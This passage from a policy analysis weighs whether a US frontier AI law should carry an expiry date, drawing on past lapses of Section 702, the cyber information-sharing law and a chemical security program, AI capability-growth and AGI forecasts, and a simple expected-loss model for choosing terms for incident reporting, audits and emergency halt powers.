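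The argument over Section 702 shows how much a change of control can matter, because both camps were trying to choose which Congress would write the renewal. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew it before January because he thought a Democratic Congress would pass a very different version, possibly with a warrant requirement. Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, also thought renewal would become much harder in the new Congress. Civil society groups asked Congress to debate the renewal separately rather than attach it to a defense bill. Macon (2026) recounts the dispute from the side of the program's critics in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*.

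The cyber law could benefit when Democrats take over the Senate's committees, because Paul will lose the chairmanship he has used to block a longer renewal. He will still be able to object to quick passage, as he did with the chemical program.

Before then, the outgoing Congress faces a December 11 deadline, when government funding expires along with the cyber law, surface transportation programs, and parts of the farm bill and several health programs. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will pass a large year-end package, extend everything again into early 2027, or combine the two. It also says part of the government could shut down if the parties can't agree.

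A law that expires on the same date as government funding is easier to renew, because Congress has strong reasons to pass a funding bill and its leaders can add an extension to it in a few lines. They could also add one to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed 65 years in a row. A frontier AI law that expired on December 11 would probably get such an extension unless the funding bill failed, which is how the cyber law lapsed in October 2025.

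The disadvantage is that nobody has time to reconsider the law. The Environmental Protection Agency's authority to charge fees under the main US law on toxic chemicals also runs to December 11. Both houses held hearings in early 2026 on bills that would have renewed the fees and amended the law. As the elections approached, Congress put off the amendments and only extended the fees, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

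### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their critics now spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants national AI rules instead of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That November, it chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target.

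On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. ARI's Brad Carson helped found it. These sums were early commitments, so they don't show which side spent more over the whole 2026 campaign.

With an expiry date, donors on both sides would know when to spend. Donors who want the law to end may need only one committee chair who will not schedule a vote, while donors who want to keep it have to help the renewal past every obstacle before the deadline. But if the skeptics in Congress prefer a weak law to none, supporters could have the advantage, because they could use the deadline to demand a stricter law.

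Voters may also limit the influence of money. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. A senator who let a frontier law lapse in 2030 might anger voters more than one who blocked a chemical security program in 2023. But the question combined AI safety with data centers, which people may dislike because of their electricity use, so the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular safeguard.

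### Safeguards against an accidental lapse

A drafter who wants an expiry date can reduce the risk of an accidental lapse, for example by including an automatic extension that continues the law for perhaps six months if the legislature has not voted on renewal by the deadline. A single extension of that length would have prevented both lapses of the cyber law, if Congress had still passed its funding bills when it did. It would only have delayed the end of the chemical program until January 2024.

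Section 702 has something like an automatic extension, because surveillance can continue under yearly certifications that a special court has already approved. The statute lapsed on June 12, 2026, but according to Macon the current certifications run until March 2027. This prevented a sudden stop but also made renewal somewhat less urgent, and by mid-November Congress had still not renewed the law. A frontier law that could be extended automatically again and again would in effect be permanent, so the drafter should allow only one automatic extension.

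The law could require both houses to vote on renewal at least 60 days before the deadline, with limited debate, so that one senator or committee chair could not prevent a vote. Congress has used procedures like this for trade agreements. The chemical program would very probably have survived such a vote in 2023. But the Constitution lets each house make its own rules, so a later Senate could set the requirement aside.

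The outcome of that vote also depends on the text put to members. In the bargaining example, a vote to renew the law unchanged at 6 would pass if the skeptic preferred 5, but fail if the skeptic preferred 2 and so would rather have no law than a law at 6. A guaranteed vote therefore works well against a lone objector, but not against a party that dislikes the law and whose consent is needed. Allowing amendments might help members find a compromise, but it would also reopen the whole bargain.

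A renewal can sometimes cover the period when a law had lapsed. One of Peters' bills would have applied the cyber law's legal protections to information that companies shared during the first lapse. A renewed frontier law could likewise require developers to report incidents that happened during a lapse, but any inspection or audit missed in that time could at best happen late.

Legislators can also choose a better date. The hypothetical audit law expires on December 31, 2030, eight weeks after a midterm election, when members who have lost their seats would still be voting and funding deadlines might be close. A date in May or June of an odd-numbered year would give a new Congress several months to work on the law with no election near. The drawback is that Congress would have no pending funding bill to which it could attach an extension. A good date also doesn't guarantee renewal. The chemical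 program was due to expire in July of an odd-numbered year, more than two months before the funding deadline, and it still lapsed.

The drafter of a state law has to check that state's legislative calendar. California's legislature normally finishes its work for the year by mid-September and New York's in June, while Illinois' main session normally runs until the end of May. A law that expired on December 31 in any of these states would in practice need renewal months earlier, unless the governor called legislators back.

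## How long a term, and which mistake costs more?

A frontier AI law that took effect in January 2027 with a three-year term would expire in January 2030. To judge whether that term is short or long, legislators need some idea of how much AI will change before then.

One widely used measure is the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works on it.

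### Three years of growth in task length

Time horizons have grown exponentially, but estimates of the doubling time vary. In January, METR (2026) published three estimates, which are shorter for later starting years. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately measures the length of cyber tasks at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half in three months, and that the next two models exceeded even the faster trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says task length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. The last column of the table extends each trend over a three-year term.

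| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 48-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 330-fold |
| METR, models since 2024 | 88.6 days | 5,300-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 23-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 200-fold |
| Anthropic, earlier trend | 7 months | 35-fold |
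| Anthropic, recent trend | 4 months | 512-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in growth after three years. METR's confidence interval for models since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which would mean growth of between about 1,200-fold and 112-fold. The rows are also less independent than they look, because Anthropic's figures appear to rest on METR's measurements, though AISI's cyber tests are separate evidence.

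All of these figures extrapolate far beyond what researchers can measure. METR warned in 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. AISI's longest cyber task takes a person 12 hours, and the institute says its curve is "not a future prediction".

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If it grew 35-fold, models could complete tasks that take a person eight months, and if it grew 512-fold, about ten years. METR added longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting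 harder to measure.

Anthropic concedes that growth may slow, because its exponential curves could turn out to be S-curves or because shortages of energy or chips could hold back progress. It considers this unlikely because no curve it can measure has started to flatten yet.

A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. Using data on how AI companies use their own models, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and Naam says the gap is widening. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness. When METR had models design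 new AI evaluations, its staff considered none useful.

Even so, models are getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The benchmark trend may be a better guide to whether AI can carry out cyberattacks than to whether it can run a research program. Models do best when they can check whether they have succeeded, and an attacker usually finds out whether an attack worked. But AISI's larger simulated attacks were on networks without active defenses, so real attacks would be harder.

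On any of these trends, a description of what models can do will probably be out of date by 2030. That is a good reason to revisit a threshold or a testing method, but not to end a duty to report incidents.

### What forecasters expect before 2030

Several people who build or study frontier models expect a major change within the first three-year term. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That target date is 22 months before the law would expire, though OpenAI may miss it.

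The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects something similar even earlier. In April its medians ranged from 2028 to 2030 for an easier milestone, AI that could take over the coding at an AI company. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

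Their main reason was a study of Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI now caused most of the acceleration. Under the forecasters' own model, the chance of an AI-driven speedup this large by November had been less than 4 percent.

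This is thin evidence for such a large revision. It concerns one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. So outsiders can't check the main conclusion. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but spending covers more than computation. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the main result.

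The leaders of Google DeepMind also now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than they did. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, defines AGI as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that his estimate fell from 5–10 years in December 2025 to 2–3 years in October 2026. His cofounder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia.

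A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a much later date. Its median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an analysis of AI forecasts, reports that the panel uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of experts in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel also answered in April and May, so its members had not seen METR's study.

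Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. By the report's own scoring, two of its ten predictions from the year before were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

The forecasts are partly compatible, because AI could automate much of AI research years before it met the panel's definition of AGI. But they raise different worries about an expiry date. If AI Futures or OpenAI is right, the critical period falls within the law's first term, so it matters most that the law's duties start early enough. Under the timetable worked out earlier for the FRONTIER Act, the six-monthly safety assessments might not begin until January 2029. The first renewal vote would then take place in conditions that today's legislators can hardly imagine, and losing the law at that point could do great harm. If the panel is right, the law would have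 to be renewed many times before AGI arrives.

### Surviving until 2050

A three-year law that began in January 2027 would need renewal in 2030, 2033, 2036, 2039, 2042, 2045 and 2048 to stay in force through the end of 2050. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other terms and shows how much task length would grow during the first term if it doubled every seven months or every four months.

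| Term | First expiry | Growth in first term | Renewals needed by 2050 | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | January 2029 | 11-fold to 64-fold | 11 | 31% |
| Three years | January 2030 | 35-fold to 512-fold | 7 | 48% |
| Five years | January 2032 | 380-fold to 33,000-fold | 4 | 66% |
| Seven years | January 2034 | 4,100-fold to 2.1 million-fold | 3 | 73% |

The growth figures for five and seven years are too large to take literally. If AI starts out able to do a task that takes a person one work week, 2.1 million-fold growth would mean it could do a task that takes a person 40,000 years. But the figures do show that a legislator who chooses a seven-year term can't plan for the AI that will exist in the term's final years.

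The survival figures assume that each renewal is independent, but renewals of the same law have a lot in common. A law might be popular and always renewed, or contested, with an 80 percent chance of renewal each time. If the two are equally likely, the chance of passing the first renewal is still 90 percent, but the chance of surviving all seven rises to 60 percent. A legislature might also make the law permanent at the first renewal, or pass it again after a lapse.

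Even if each renewal is likely, the risk that a law will lapse is considerable over many votes. A three-year law would need about a 97 percent chance at each renewal to have an 80 percent chance of surviving until 2050. Congress let the chemical security program lapse despite overwhelming support.

### Keeping a bad rule or losing a good one

Hassabis thinks "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He was arguing against writing rules before people understand the technology better, not about how long rules should last. The same article says he had recently warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised safety standards. The two views are compatible, since a bad rule and a missing safeguard can each do harm.

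A simple model helps to show when an expiry date makes things better overall. It uses six quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the rule is bad.
- *a* is the chance that the legislature repeals a bad permanent rule anyway.
- *r_b* is the chance that it renews a bad rule.
- *r_g* is the chance that it renews a good rule.
- *b* is the cost of keeping a bad rule.
- *g* is the cost of losing a good rule.

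A permanent rule causes a loss only if it is bad and stays in force, so its expected loss is *q*(1 − *a*)*b*. An expiring rule causes a loss if it is bad and legislators renew it, or if it is good and they let it lapse, so its expected loss is *q* · *r_b* · *b* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r_g*)*g*.

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. In this example, the legislature repeals half of all bad permanent rules, and it renews 30 percent of bad expiring rules and 90 percent of good ones. Keeping a bad rule counts as a loss of 1.

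| Chance that the rule is bad | Cost of losing a good rule | Expected loss if permanent | Expected loss if expiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With a 30 percent chance that the rule is bad, the permanent version is slightly better. The expiry date produces a gain of 0.06 from removing more bad rules, but a loss of 0.07 from losing some good ones. At 40 percent, the gain rises to 0.08 and the loss falls to 0.06, so the expiring version is better. If losing a good rule does three times as much harm, the gain is still 0.08 but the loss rises to 0.18, and the permanent version is better again.

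With these renewal and repeal rates, an expiry date is worthwhile if the chance that the rule is bad exceeds one in three, assuming the two mistakes are equally harmful. If losing a good rule is three times as harmful as keeping a bad one, the chance has to exceed 60 percent. If keeping a bad rule is three times as harmful as losing a good one, which is closer to Hassabis's remark, the chance only has to exceed about 14 percent.

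Losing a good federal rule costs less if states can then enforce their own laws.

If the legislature would repeal at least 70 percent of bad permanent rules anyway, an expiry date removes no more of them and only puts good rules at risk. Several states changed their AI laws within two years, which suggests their repeal rate may be high, although they mostly made these changes before the laws' duties took effect.

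Congress is probably much slower to repeal a bad rule. If it repeals only 10 percent of them, the loss from a permanent rule in the last row of the table rises from 0.20 to 0.36, and the expiring version, at 0.30, becomes the better choice. But a slow Congress is also more likely to miss a renewal. If it renews only 80 percent of good rules, the loss from the expiring version rises from 0.30 to 0.48. So Congress's decades-long failure to fix the email privacy rule does not settle whether its frontier AI laws should expire.

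An expiry date is useful only if legislators can tell good rules from bad ones and act on the difference. If they add an extension to a funding bill without reviewing the law, as Congress did three times with the cyber information-sharing law, they may renew good and bad rules equally often. Suppose they renew 90 percent of each, the rule has a 40 percent chance of being bad, and keeping a bad rule does as much harm as losing a good one. The expiring version's loss is then 0.42, more than twice that of the permanent version. A legislature that doesn't expect to fund a serious evaluation should probably not set an expiry date.

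### What the model leaves out

Renewal takes work even when it succeeds. If the rule has a 40 percent chance of being bad and the two mistakes are equally harmful, the expiring version is better by only 0.02, or 2 percent of the harm a bad rule does. A renewal fight more burdensome than that would cancel the advantage.

Legislators can also repeal a good permanent rule, which the model assumes never happens. If they repealed 5 percent of good rules, the loss from the permanent version in the first row would rise from 0.15 to 0.185, and the expiring version would be better at 0.16. This risk matters most for rules that rest on an executive order, since a president can revoke an order alone.

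Partial amendment mostly helps permanent laws. Suppose a regulator can remove half the harm of any bad rule still in force. If there is a 40 percent chance that the rule is bad and both mistakes would be equally harmful, the loss falls to 0.10 for the permanent version and 0.12 for the expiring one. The expiry date helps less because less harm is left for it to remove. Legislators who give a regulator real power to update a law therefore have less need to make it expire.

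Tying expiry to AI capabilities improves the result only slightly. Suppose the loss from a good rule lapsing is 5 when AI is dangerous and 1 when it is not, the two situations are equally likely, and the law continues automatically when AI is dangerous. Good rules then lapse only when they matter least. But bad rules also continue automatically, and with a 40 percent chance that a rule is bad, the expected loss falls only from 0.30 to 0.29. A short extension followed by a vote, as suggested earlier, would do better.

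The model also covers only one deadline. If the deadline repeats, most of the benefit of expiry comes early, because the first few votes remove most of the bad rules, while every vote puts the good ones at risk. With a 40 percent chance that the rule is bad, and if losing a good rule is as harmful as keeping a bad one, the expected loss is 0.18 after one deadline, 0.15 after two, 0.17 after three and 0.21 after four. On these numbers, a law should face one or two expiry dates and then become permanent. That conclusion is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because a rule that was good in 2030 may be bad by 2036.

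### Different terms for different duties

A frontier law contains several duties, and legislators don't have to give them all the same term.

**Incident reporting.** Legislators are fairly unlikely to get this duty wrong, and keeping a slightly outdated form would do little harm. But losing the duty could leave officials unaware of a growing danger. With a 10 percent chance that the rule is bad, a loss of 0.2 from keeping it if so, and a loss of 1 from dropping a good one, the expected loss is 0.01 if the duty is permanent and about 0.10 if it expires. It should therefore be permanent. If the law cannot pass without an expiry date, seven years would be better than three. Legislators will also need the incident reports when they decide whether to renew the other duties, so this one should outlast them.

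OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's redactions show why such a duty might be useful, but nobody has settled what to measure. OpenAI changed its own method between September and November, according to Naam. Legislators could make the duty permanent but give the list of required measures a two-year term, with the old list staying in force until officials adopt a new one.

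The same precaution applies to the compute threshold. If it expired, nobody would know which companies the remaining duties covered. A regulator could instead reset it every two years, up or down.

The chance of a mistake is higher with audits, because nobody yet knows whether outside auditors will catch what companies miss. If audits begin in January 2028, as in Illinois, a three-year law that expires in January 2030 allows at most two yearly rounds, and legislators would probably have to vote on renewal before they had seen the second. A five-year law that expires in January 2032 allows four rounds, with three complete before the final year. Five years therefore seems better than three. If legislators insist on three, they could count them from the first audit rather than from the day the law takes effect.

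The model's results are also closest for an audit requirement, so a legislature that doesn't reliably renew laws could reasonably make the requirement permanent and fund a review of it.

If a law lets officials halt a model, a mistaken order could keep a useful model off the market, and officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike. Lacking the power when a model is about to cause a catastrophe could be far worse. Because both mistakes are very harmful, higher stakes alone don't favor either a permanent law or one that expires. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, an expiry date is worthwhile whenever the chance that the power is badly designed exceeds one in three, however great the harm.

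That chance is probably higher for a new emergency power than for a reporting duty, which is a reason to make the power temporary. But frightened legislators may renew a bad emergency power as readily as a good one. If they renewed 60 percent of bad powers instead of 30 percent, the permanent version would be better at any level of risk. The expiry date therefore needs a public record of each order and what happened afterwards.

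Three years looks like the best term for such a power. A two-year term would end in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The outgoing Congress would have to renew the power in the weeks after a presidential election. With a three-year term, the new Congress would have about a year to decide. A term of five or seven years would let officials hold a power they might misuse for much longer without a vote. The single automatic extension described earlier would protect against an accidental lapse.
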